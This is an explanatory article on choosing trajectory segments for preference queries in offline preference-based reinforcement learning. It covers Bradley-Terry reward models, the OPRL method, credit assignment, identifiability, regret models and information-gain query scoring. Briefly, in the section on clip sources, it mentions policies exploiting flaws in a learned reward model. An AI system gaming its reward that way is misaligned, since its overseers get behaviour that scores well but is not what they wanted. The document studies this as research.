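# Choosing trajectory segments for preference queries in offline reinforcement learning

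## Learning a reward by comparing recorded behaviour

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a machine to behave as a person wants, using recorded behaviour and the person's answers to questions of the form "which of these two short clips is better?" The recordings might come from a robot, a simulated vehicle or a program playing a game, and nothing in them marks any moment as good or bad. A computer uses the answers to build a numerical measure of what the person likes, then uses that measure and the recordings to work out how to act. Because the person's time is scarce and a dataset of a million recorded steps contains far more pairs of clips than anybody could compare, it matters which pairs the person sees.

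### Rewards, policies and trajectories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the position and speed of a ball in a maze. The agent, the program in control, takes an action, such as a push to the left, and the world moves to a next state. A transition consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state that followed. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of consecutive transitions, and a segment is a short contiguous piece of a trajectory, which a person watches as a clip. The agent acts by a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability depending on the state.

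A reward is a number that measures how desirable a state, or a state-action pair, is. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The partial return of a segment is the undiscounted sum of its rewards. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward function defines what the agent should do and the learning algorithm works out how to do it.

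Somebody has to supply that reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal often produces behaviour that scores well but leaves the person dissatisfied. People can't always demonstrate the task either, since few can steer a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own. They may still recognise a good attempt, which is all they need to do to compare two. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still calls reward design "a daunting challenge" in many real applications.

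### Learning from a fixed dataset

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm receives a fixed dataset of transitions that some other, possibly unknown, policy collected earlier, and it has to produce the best policy it can before interacting with the environment. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where hospitals hold long records of past treatments but no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients.

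The main difficulty is actions that are absent from the data. To do better than the recorded behaviour, a policy has to act differently, and the data don't show what would happen then. Most algorithms estimate a value for each combination of state and action, which is the return expected after taking that action in that state. A neural network trained on the recorded combinations also produces values for combinations that never occurred, but those are guesses. Learning then takes the maximum over possible actions, which tends to select a guess that is too high. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the result as gross overestimation, with policies that exploit value that does not exist. An online agent would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't try the action to find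 out.

Small errors also compound, because one wrong action can lead to a state unlike anything in the data, where the policy's low error rate no longer holds and further mistakes follow. Levine and colleagues illustrate this under the generous assumption that the dataset lists the correct action for every state in it. If a policy trained to imitate those actions errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones, the best possible guarantee on its number of mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε. If the learner could also visit new states under its own policy and be given the correct actions there, the guarantee would grow only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, these terms come to 10 mistakes and 0.1.

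The usual remedy is to stay close to the data. Some algorithms constrain the new policy to resemble the one that made the recordings, and others deliberately keep their value estimates low. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates only recorded actions, but gives more weight to an action if the return that followed it was higher than the estimated value of the state. But if the recordings don't include the states that a good policy needs to reach, an algorithm may have no way to discover them. Levine and colleagues therefore assume adequate coverage, meaning that the dataset contains enough of the states a good policy would visit and the actions it would take. They add that they know of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

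### Turning answers into a reward

In the preference setting the recorded transitions carry no rewards, so the rewards have to come from the person's answers. The standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) and R(B) for the partial returns of two segments. The model assumes that

P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

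Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))), a logistic function of the difference in partial return. Partial returns of 3 and 2 give a 73% chance of preferring the first segment. Equal returns give 50%, and a difference of 5 gives over 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo system in chess, which estimates one player's chance of beating another from the difference in their ratings.

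A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a state (in some versions a state and an action) and outputs a predicted reward. Adding up its outputs over a segment gives a predicted partial return, and the formula above turns two of those into a predicted answer. Training adjusts the network so that the person's actual answers become likely, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

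loss = −Σ [ y log P(A) + (1 − y) log P(B) ],

where P(A) and P(B) are the predicted chances of each choice, the sum runs over all answered pairs, and y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. With predicted partial returns of 3 and 2, the answer "A" adds 0.31 to the loss and the answer "B" adds 1.31, so training pushes hardest on answers that contradict a confident prediction. The person never scores a single step. Which moments of a clip earned the preference is something the network has to infer from many comparisons.

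People do not always behave as the formula assumes. Christiano and colleagues let them judge two clips equally good, which sets y to one half, or impossible to compare, which removes the pair from the data. They also assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the question is easy, whereas the plain formula's error rate approaches zero as the gap between the clips grows. The basic model is still in use. Yang and colleagues use the same preference formula and loss, but their theory fits the return of a whole trajectory instead of a reward for each step.

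### The OPRL loop

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) combines these parts in a method called Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), which works as follows.

1. Cut the recorded trajectories into segments and form random pairs. Each pair is a possible query, and together they make up the query pool.
2. Show the person a few pairs drawn at random and store the answers.
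3. Train several reward models on those answers, identical except for their random starting weights. Such a group is an ensemble.
4. Give every pair in the pool an acquisition score, a number for how useful an answer is expected to be, based on how far the models differ about that pair.
5. Show the person the pair with the highest score, store the answer and train the models again. Return to step 4 until the budget of questions runs out.
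6. Label every transition in the dataset with the learned reward.
7. Run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the labelled dataset.

The starting queries are random because, before any answers arrive, the models differ only because of their starting weights, and the spread in their predictions carries no information about the person's preferences. In the maze tasks, Shin and colleagues began with 5 pairs and added one per round. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose state takes 17 numbers to describe instead of the maze's 4, they began with 50 pairs and added 10 per round. They used ensembles of seven models and also tried a substitute that needs less computation, a single network that randomly switches off some of its units on each pass, so that repeated passes give a spread of predictions.

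Scoring the pool is fast, because the models only evaluate stored states and can do so in parallel. The search can also stop when time runs out and return the best pair found so far. Retraining is slower. In a pilot study with six participants, Shin and colleagues could not retrain the ensemble quickly enough between questions, so they had each participant answer 100 random queries in advance and let the method choose among the answered pairs.

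Step 6 is the most demanding step for the reward model. In the smaller maze, the model has to assign rewards to a million transitions based on only 15 answers, and nobody has watched nearly all of those transitions. The policy algorithm then treats the learned reward as if it were the true one. Any offline algorithm can therefore be used in step 7 (Shin and colleagues mostly used AWR), but mistakes in the reward also affect the policy. Some newer methods skip the reward model and fit a policy directly to the preferences. Yang and colleagues kept the two stages so that they could keep using established offline algorithms.

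### Where the clips come from

Preference queries are older than OPRL, but earlier methods had to produce new behaviour to ask about. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, drew pairs of candidate policies, ran both from the same starting state, usually for 10 steps, and had an expert pick the run closer to the desired behaviour. This requires a simulator that can start from any state the method picks. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, synthesised trajectories directly. In a driving domain, their method searched for pairs of trajectories that obeyed the system's dynamics and for which the expert's answer would rule out as much as possible of the space of candidate reward functions.

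Christiano and colleagues did not use resets. Their agent trained continuously while human raters compared clips of one to two seconds from its latest attempts, mainly pairs on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. When a policy learns to exploit a flaw in the reward model, the exploit turns up in the next batch of clips and the raters can mark it down. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training prevented this kind of exploitation. A fully offline method lacks this safeguard because its clips come from stored data.

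*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the offline idea with a method called T-REX. It starts from a set of recorded demonstrations, sometimes as few as nine, ranked from worst to best. In their robot experiments, Brown and colleagues cut random 50-step pieces from these recordings, formed 5,000 pairs, and gave each piece the rank of the recording it came from. Learning the reward this way requires no environment. However, T-REX does not include a way to choose which comparisons to ask for, and Brown and colleagues still trained the final policy by trial and error in a simulator.

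In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) used recorded behaviour both for preference queries and to train the policy. Showing a person a recorded segment only requires replaying it. They called the method OPAL. The 2023 paper uses the same algorithm under the name OPRL and adds the pilot study.

Choosing segments from a pool is easy and safe, but it limits the comparisons to recorded behaviour. Synthesising segments makes it possible to construct a comparison that would separate two hypotheses about the person's preferences, provided there is an accurate enough model of the dynamics. Fresh rollouts need no such model, but the agent has to act to produce them, which can be slow or dangerous outside a simulator. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRED* that pools can miss the rare scenarios that would identify the true reward. Their method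 samples several possible reward functions, computes the trajectory that each would favour, and changes the surroundings, for example by turning grass into gravel on a delivery robot's route. Their objection to pools is serious where a simulator exists. It has less force when the policy must also be learned from recordings, because such a policy has to stay near the recorded behaviour and gains little from the person's preferences about anything far from it.

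### Benchmark data and simulated answers

Most experiments in this field use D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public collection of tasks built for offline reinforcement learning. Each task combines a fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for evaluating the finished policy, because estimating a policy's quality from recordings alone is still unreliable.

The datasets differ mainly in who or what produced the behaviour. For the running and hopping robots, "random" data come from an untrained network and "medium" data from a policy whose training stopped early. In Maze2D, a planner steers a ball to a series of randomly chosen goals, without regard to the goal used in the test. To find a short path to the test goal, an algorithm has to combine pieces of different recordings, such as one from A to B and another from B to C, which Fu and colleagues call stitching.

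*D5RL* (2024), which proposes a successor to the D4RL benchmark, reports that scores on the most widely used datasets are approaching their ceiling and that the tasks may not be realistic. Researchers still use D4RL, for example in the *GoldenStart* (2026) experiments with a four-legged robot in a maze and a robotic hand.

The D4RL datasets include a true reward for every transition. Preference researchers hide this reward from the learner and use it to answer the queries: a program adds up the true rewards in each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. These answers, called oracle labels, need no human annotators and are the same for every method under comparison. Researchers can also use the hidden reward to score the final policy. However, oracle labels are less noisy than a person's answers. An oracle always picks a segment with a partial return of 2.01 over one with 2.00,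 while under the Bradley-Terry model a person would do so 50.2% of the time.

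## What a comparison of two segments reveals

A person's choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information. A yes-or-no answer provides one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and this halves the number of equally plausible possibilities. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) gives this limit as the reason learning from preferences takes so many answers. OPRL's 15 answers in the smaller maze could single out one reward function from at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 equally likely candidates. A neural network can represent far more reward functions than that, so much of the finished reward model depends on how the network generalises from a few answers to similar states.

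Most answers provide less than the one-bit limit. If the computer can already predict with 90% confidence which clip the person will choose, the choice provides 0.47 bits on average. Human error reduces the amount further. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and the person has a 73% chance of choosing clip A under one and a 73% chance of choosing clip B under the other. The answer then provides only 0.16 bits about which reward function is right. Offering "equally good" as a third answer raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

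### From a whole segment to single steps

An answer constrains sums of rewards and leaves the single steps open. How much it reveals about any one step depends on what the two segments have in common. Suppose a person prefers a two-step segment through states a and b to one through states a and c. The difference in partial return is

(r(a) + r(b)) − (r(a) + r(c)) = r(b) − r(c).

The shared state cancels. The answer is direct evidence that the person values b above c, and it provides no evidence about a.

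Suppose two 50-step segments, the length Brown and colleagues used in their robot experiments, have no states in common. No rewards cancel, so the answer constrains only a combination of 100 rewards. The person may have chosen segment A because of one good moment near its end, because the robot stumbled in segment B, or because A looked slightly better throughout. Working out which steps led to the preference is called credit assignment.

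Training initially gives every step in the chosen segment equal credit, so a step the person ignored gets as much as the step that decided the choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −log P(A). Raising the predicted reward of any single step in A by a small amount δ lowers the loss by (1 − P(A))δ, and lowering the predicted reward of any single step in B by δ has the same effect. Further comparisons correct the misplaced credit because irrelevant states appear in both chosen and rejected segments, so the upward and downward adjustments to their predicted rewards roughly cancel. After only 15 answers, many of these adjustments have not yet cancelled.

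One reason to choose overlapping segments is that when two segments differ in only one respect, a preference between them can be attributed to that difference, as in a controlled experiment. But if the segments are too alike, the person comparing them can't tell them apart.

### How long a segment should be

Shorter segments also make credit assignment easier. With one-step segments, an answer compares only two rewards. But a single step may show a robot's leg in mid-air without showing whether the robot is about to stride or fall. Small differences in reward also add up over longer segments. If one way of running earns 0.02 more per step than another, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a 50.5% chance of winning a one-step comparison. Over 50 steps, the difference reaches 1 and the chance rises to 73%.

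In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared clips with single frames on simulated robots and found that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to produce the same results. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent a while just understanding the situation, and beyond a certain length their response time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which that proportion held, and raters answered the average query in three to five seconds. Compared with earlier experiments in which people judged whole trajectories, the researchers collected about 100 times as many comparisons for less than 10 times as much human time.

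In the video game Qbert, the agent never got past the first level when it learned from human answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps in 30 small grid worlds, using 3 to 3,000 computed answers. When they generated and interpreted the answers with the partial-return model, longer segments led to near-optimal policies more often. The effect was large when the answers contained no errors and smaller when they did. They explain the result as a trade-off in which a longer segment makes credit harder to assign but covers more transitions and more unusual combinations of events.

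However, a program can add up 20 rewards as easily as one, so the experiment leaves out the time a person would spend watching. Both studies support using fairly long segments if the number of answers is fixed. If the total viewing and answering time is fixed instead, the timing results of Christiano and colleagues support using the shortest clips that people can readily understand.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

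Some features of a reward function make no difference to any answer. The simplest is a constant added to the reward at every step. Let c be the constant and let both segments have k steps. Their partial returns become R(A) + kc and R(B) + kc, and the difference between them is

(R(A) + kc) − (R(B) + kc) = R(A) − R(B).

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change this difference when the segments are equally long, so the predicted answers and the training loss stay the same. Equal-length comparisons therefore can't distinguish the original reward from the shifted one, however many are collected.

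Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the predicted answer to any comparison of equal-length segments. For many tasks this is harmless. If every episode lasts H steps, the constant adds cH to the undiscounted return of every trajectory, and the ranking of policies does not change. The constant matters when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. A 5-step route has a return of −5 and a 50-step route has a return of −50, so the agent should take the shorter route. Adding 2 to every reward changes these returns to 5 and 50, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

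Knox and colleagues encountered this problem with human preferences about a delivery van on a grid. They scored policies on a scale where 0 matches random driving and 1 is optimal. When they left out pairs containing a segment that ended early, the reward learned from partial returns led to a policy that scored −12.7. With those pairs included, the same method came close to optimal. They had padded each early-ending segment with dummy steps whose reward was fixed at zero. Adding a constant c to the reward of every real step therefore adds 2c to a segment with two real steps and one dummy step, but 3c to a segment with three real steps, so the constant no longer cancels. This remedy assumes that people attach no value to the time after an episode ends, which Knox and colleagues doubt is always true.

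Christiano and colleagues avoided the issue by removing early endings from their robot tasks, so a fall incurred a penalty instead of ending the episode. Researchers with a fixed dataset can't change where the recordings stop. Shin and colleagues point out that even a constant reward then has an effect under AWR, because a positive constant gives more weight to actions from longer recordings and a negative one gives more weight to actions from shorter ones.

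*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses in general what comparisons can determine. It calls a reward function partially identifiable if other reward functions would fit the data equally well even with infinitely many answers. One of its theorems states that answers following the Bradley-Terry model determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, including the constant, when segments of any length can be compared, even an empty one. An empty segment has a partial return of zero, so how often a person prefers a single transition to an empty segment reveals that transition's reward. A dataset of equal-length clips contains no such comparison, so the theorem is consistent with the result about constants.

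The same theorem depends on people making mistakes. If a person always picks the segment with the higher partial return, the answers show only how the segments rank. If mistakes become more common as the difference in partial return shrinks, as in the Bradley-Terry model, their frequency also shows how large the difference is. Oracle labels contain no mistakes, so they provide less information about the size of the difference than labels from a person who follows the model.

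An example from Knox and colleagues shows why the size matters. A safe action earns 0, and a risky action has an equal chance of earning either a prize or −10. An error-free judge prefers winning the prize to playing safe, and playing safe to losing 10, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action earns −0.5 on average with a prize of 9 and 0.5 with a prize of 11, so the best action depends on the prize even though the judge gives the same answers in both cases.

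Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless if the only goal is to find the best policy in the same environment. They name error-free comparisons as an exception, because a ranking is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. Their results assume unlimited data in which every pair recurs many times. In practice, a person who answers 15 queries sees each pair once, so we can't measure how often they would make a mistake on it.

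### Whether people judge by partial return

All of this assumes that people compare the rewards inside the two clips. They may also consider where a clip leads. Suppose a ball has to reach a goal, and each clip lasts four steps. In the first clip, the ball starts five steps away, heads straight for the goal, and ends one step away. In the second, it starts two steps away, moves back and forth, and ends where it began. Most people would probably prefer the first clip.

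If the true reward is −1 per step until the ball arrives, both clips have a partial return of −4, and the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward that rises near the goal, as in OPRL's maze tasks, gives a worse result. If the reward is exp(−d) at distance d, the direct clip earns 0.57 and the wandering clip earns 1.01, so an oracle would always choose the wandering clip.

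Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return obtainable from state s. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end)).

The preference probability is again a logistic function, now of the difference in regret, and the segment with less regret is more likely to be preferred. With a reward of −1 per step, V\* is minus the number of steps to the goal. The direct clip has a regret of −5 − (−4 − 1) = 0, and the wandering clip has a regret of −2 − (−4 − 2) = 4. The model therefore gives the direct clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

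When chance affects the outcome, regret is instead the total expected return lost by not taking the best available action at each step. Buying a winning lottery ticket gives a high partial return but still counts as a bad decision.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea on people recruited online, who were taught the delivery task with rewards expressed in dollars. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount for each move. After removing participants who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people about three-step segments. The regret model predicted these answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual choice a probability of roughly 56%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicted individual answers well.

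Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model, which shows more clearly what people attended to. It has separate weights for a segment's partial return, the value of its last state and the value of its first state. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the last state's weight was 0.94 and the first state's was −0.53. Preferences based on partial return alone would give weights of 1, 0 and 0, and preferences based on regret would give 1, 1 and −1. So the participants cared about where a segment ended almost as much as about the rewards within it, but they adjusted for its starting point only about half as much as regret prescribes.

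This is good evidence that partial return leaves something out, though it comes from one small task. The participants had learned the rewards and driven the van themselves, so they could judge how promising a position was, but somebody watching an unfamiliar robot may not be able to.

Regret is also harder to compute, because V\* changes whenever the reward function being learned changes. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using 70 policies prepared in advance and a reward built from six features. On small subsets of about 18 to 90 human answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model. On larger subsets, both models always did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accepts that regret fits human answers better, but notes that partial return remains appealing because it is simpler and so much research builds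 on it.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge segments by regret but the reward model is trained as if they judged by partial return. The model then learns to predict an action's optimal advantage, which is the expected return after the action minus the expected return after the best action. Optimal advantage is zero for the best actions and negative for all others, so a policy that maximises its sum still takes the best actions. But adding the same constant to every learned value doesn't change comparisons between equal-length segments, so the preferences can't determine that constant. If the learned values are all slightly too high, the agent again gains by prolonging the episode.

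Knox and colleagues also found in simulation that interpreting regret-based answers as partial returns worked better than interpreting partial-return answers as regret. This is a practical argument for keeping the simpler partial-return model while nobody knows how a particular person judges segments.

### Judging steps in hindsight

In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) argue instead that people judge an action in light of what followed it, so the reward for a step should depend on the later part of the segment.

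The main example is a choice between a gamble, which leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, and a safe option, which always leads to a neutral state. The training set contains four comparisons. In three of them, a winning gamble beats something else, and in the fourth, the safe option beats a losing gamble. An ordinary reward model divides the credit for a win between the gamble and the good state that followed it. In almost half of 500 training runs, the model rated the gamble above the safe option, although it predicted all four answers correctly in every run.

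Hindsight preference learning tackles this in three stages:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled recordings to compress the next several steps after each state and action into a short code, and to estimate which codes are likely to follow.
2. Train the reward model on the answers, giving it the state, the action and the code for what actually happened next.
3. To label a transition, draw several likely codes for that state and action and average the predicted rewards.

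The gamble now earns a high reward only when a win follows. The recordings contain far more losses than wins, so the gamble's average reward is low, and the method consistently rated the safe choice higher.

The answers in this example come from the true rewards, so it shows a failure of credit assignment, not how people think. The failure arose because wins were common in the compared segments but rare in the environment. A query selection method that deliberately picks unusual segments can create the same mismatch, and a reward model that fits every answer may still be wrong about the action.

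The evidence from human answers is indirect. Gao and colleagues trained policies from existing human preferences and scored them with the benchmarks' own rewards. On recordings of a person controlling a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, their method scored 70.9 and the ordinary reward model 14.1. Their method also scored higher on one dataset for a hopping robot (83.0 against 64.3), but lower on one for a walking robot (64.1 against 69.5). Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for their method on the pen task. These results suggest that looking ahead often helps produce a useful reward, but the better policies could come from the extra training on unlabelled recordings. Knox and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they measured how well each model predicted what people chose.

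In OPRL's larger maze, 15 answers were too few for the policy to match one trained on the true reward. Shin and colleagues conjecture that comparisons of trajectories suit such tasks poorly because the destination matters more than the path. The answers were oracle labels, so human judgement can't be the cause. Credit assignment is a more likely explanation. The learned reward has to peak at one particular place, but the ball in the recordings travels between random places, and each answer spreads credit along the ball's whole path. The size of the maze may matter too, because a larger maze has more possible goal locations and the number of answers stayed the same.

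## Scoring a query by uncertainty about the reward

In OPRL, the best query is the one whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the reward function, whether or not that answer would change the final policy. Finding it requires a representation of the uncertainty left after the answers so far and a formula for how much of it one more answer would remove.

Bayesian statistics defines both exactly. A prior distribution gives every candidate reward function a probability before any answers arrive. After each answer, we multiply each candidate's probability by the chance of that answer under that candidate, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is the posterior distribution. In the earlier example, the two reward functions are equally likely, and the person has a 73% chance of choosing clip A under the first and a 27% chance under the second. If the person chooses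 A, the probability of the first function rises from 50% to 73%, and that of the second falls to 27%.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution. For two possibilities with probabilities q and 1 − q, it is

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which equals 1 bit when q is 0.5 and 0 when q is 0 or 1. In the example, the entropy falls from 1 bit to h(0.73) = 0.84 bits, which is where the earlier figure of 0.16 bits comes from.

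A reward model in OPRL is a network with five hidden layers and about 180,000 weights, so no computer can go through every candidate reward model. Shin and colleagues instead approximate the posterior with a small set of reward models, and they compared two ways of producing the set.

### Ensembles

The first is the ensemble of seven networks. All seven are trained on the same answers, so they should agree about segments like those the person has judged, but they may differ elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues also varied the training data by giving each network its own random resample of the answers, with some repeated and others left out. Shin and colleagues found that different starting weights were enough to produce a diverse set.

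An ensemble only approximates the posterior. A true posterior sample would contain reward functions in proportion to their probability, including many that fit the answers slightly less well than the best ones, but training pushes every network towards a best fit. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes an ensemble as replacing the posterior with an average of single points, each at a local optimum.

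Ordinary training also does nothing to make the networks compute different functions. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) points out that two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function, so seven networks may represent fewer than seven different functions. The problem is worse for larger networks because they are less sensitive to their starting weights. The paper adds a term to the training rule that pushes the members away from each other, and proves that such an ensemble converges to the true posterior as the number of members grows without limit.

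Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer identify the lack of a proper prior as another weakness in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If every reward observed so far is zero, all the networks in an ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in states far from any data. They add to each network a second network with fixed random weights, and train only the first so that the sum fits the data. The trained network learns to offset the random one near the data, but predictions far from the data still differ across the ensemble because each member has a different random network.

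Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) found some evidence of this lack of variety in preference learning. In *PB²*, they trained several agents in a two-dimensional navigation task, each on a different member of a reward ensemble. The learned reward functions looked much alike and the agents' paths overlapped heavily. In their experiments, a group of agents trained this way behaved like an existing algorithm that uses a single best-fitting reward and ignores uncertainty. However, they measured variety in the agents' behaviour. Two reward functions can lead to similar behaviour and still disagree about a particular pair of clips, so such an ensemble may still be useful for choosing queries.

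Shin and colleagues varied the size of the ensemble on recordings of a hopping robot. When they used the models' disagreement to choose queries, the final policies scored 1,025 with three models, 1,116 with seven and 1,100 with fourteen. But a policy trained on the same recordings with a constant reward scored 1,193, so these differences are little evidence of how well each ensemble represented uncertainty.

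### Dropout

The second method uses a single network with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. Dropout was originally meant to stop a network from relying too heavily on any one unit during training, and programmers normally turn it off when the network makes predictions. OPRL leaves it on and uses 30 passes through the network as 30 sampled reward models. For a pass to represent a single reward function, the same units must be off for both segments in a pair.

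In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) gave this practice a theoretical basis by proving that training with dropout before every layer of weights amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. The true posterior is too complicated to compute, so the method searches for the closest match among distributions that randomly set parts of the weight matrices to zero.

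Shin and colleagues applied dropout only to the last layer, which further restricts the family of models it can sample. The earlier layers produce the same output on every pass, so the 30 sampled models differ only in how they combine that output. If the earlier layers have not learned to detect something the person cares about, the spread between passes can't show that it is missing.

Osband and colleagues prove a more basic limitation of dropout. Its spread does not change when every data point is duplicated, whereas a real posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. In the two-function example, one choice of A raises the first function's probability to 73%, and ten independent choices of A would raise it to 99.995%. A dropout network trained on ten copies of the same answer ends up with the same spread as one trained on a single copy. Osband and colleagues concede that the case is somewhat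 contrived, and some later versions of dropout tune the rate to the data. In query selection, the spread may stay wide on a question that the person's answers have already settled.

### Disagreement and information gain

Both methods produce a set of sampled reward models, and either acquisition score can use them. For disagreement, each model votes for the segment with the higher predicted partial return. If a share p of the models votes for the first segment, then

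disagreement = p(1 − p),

which is the variance of a yes-or-no vote. It is 0.25 when the votes split evenly and 0 when they are unanimous. An ensemble of seven can produce only four different scores: 0, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.24. Christiano and colleagues, whose method OPRL follows here, called selection by ensemble variance "a crude approximation" and found that it made results worse in some tasks.

Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior. Write θ for the reward model, D for the answers so far and y for the answer to the new query. Then

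information gain = H(θ | D) − E[H(θ | D, y)],

where H is entropy and the expectation E averages over the two possible answers, weighted by their predicted chances. Computing this directly is slow, because it requires a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate query. A pool of 10,000 pairs would need 20,000 of them. The posterior also covers so many weights that its entropy is hard to estimate at all.

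Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by rearranging the formula. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out the steps. The expected fall in entropy equals the average of log [p(θ | D, y) / p(θ | D)], taken over reward models and answers. By Bayes' rule, that ratio is the same as p(y | θ) / p(y | D). Substituting it and separating the two logarithms gives

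information gain = H(y | D) − E[H(y | θ)],

where the expectation now averages over reward models. Every entropy in this version concerns a single yes-or-no answer. Suppose M sampled models predict chances P₁ to P_M that the person prefers the first segment. The score is then approximately

h(average of P₁ … P_M) − average of h(P₁) … h(P_M).

In the two-function example, this is h(0.5) − h(0.73) = 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits, the same as before.

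The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how uncertain the answer is when the models are taken together. The second term is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which measures how uncertain the answer would still be if we knew which model was right. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves the uncertainty that an answer can resolve.

An example with four models shows how the two scores differ. In pair A, each model predicts a near tie, with partial returns that differ by only 0.04. In pair B, each model confidently predicts a preference, with partial returns that differ by 2.9, but two models predict a preference for the first segment and two for the second. In pair C, all four models confidently predict a preference for the first segment.

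| Pair | Predicted chance that the person prefers the first segment | Disagreement | Entropy of the averaged prediction (bits) | Average entropy of the predictions (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Disagreement ranks pairs A and B equally because it depends only on which segment each model prefers, not on how confident the model is. But every model considers the two possible answers about pair A nearly equally likely, so either answer would hardly favour one model over another. An answer about pair B would be strong evidence for two models and against the other two. The information gain for pair B is more than 2,000 times that for pair A.

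Using either score would rule out pair C, even though all four models could be wrong about it. A score based on differences between models can't detect a mistake they all share, so the lack of variety in ensembles matters for query selection.

Predictive entropy is a simpler score that uses only the first term of information gain. It gives pairs A and B the same score, 1 bit, because both averaged predictions are 0.5. Houlsby and colleagues explain that it doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the model from randomness in the answer, and cite demonstrations in which it repeatedly selects cases close to the decision boundary. In preference learning, that boundary consists of pairs whose two clips the models rate equally, including pairs of nearly identical clips.

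Whether pair A is a poor query depends on who answers it. The version of the Bradley-Terry model that Shin and colleagues use for information gain multiplies each partial return by a constant β, and a larger β means fewer errors. As β grows, every prediction moves towards 0 or 1, the second term disappears, and information gain ranks pairs in the same order as disagreement. A judge who never makes mistakes would pick the better segment in pair A, and that answer would eliminate two of the four models. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable score for oracle labels, but it is harder to justify for people, who can't reliably see a difference of 0.04. Comparing the scores in practice requires experiments.

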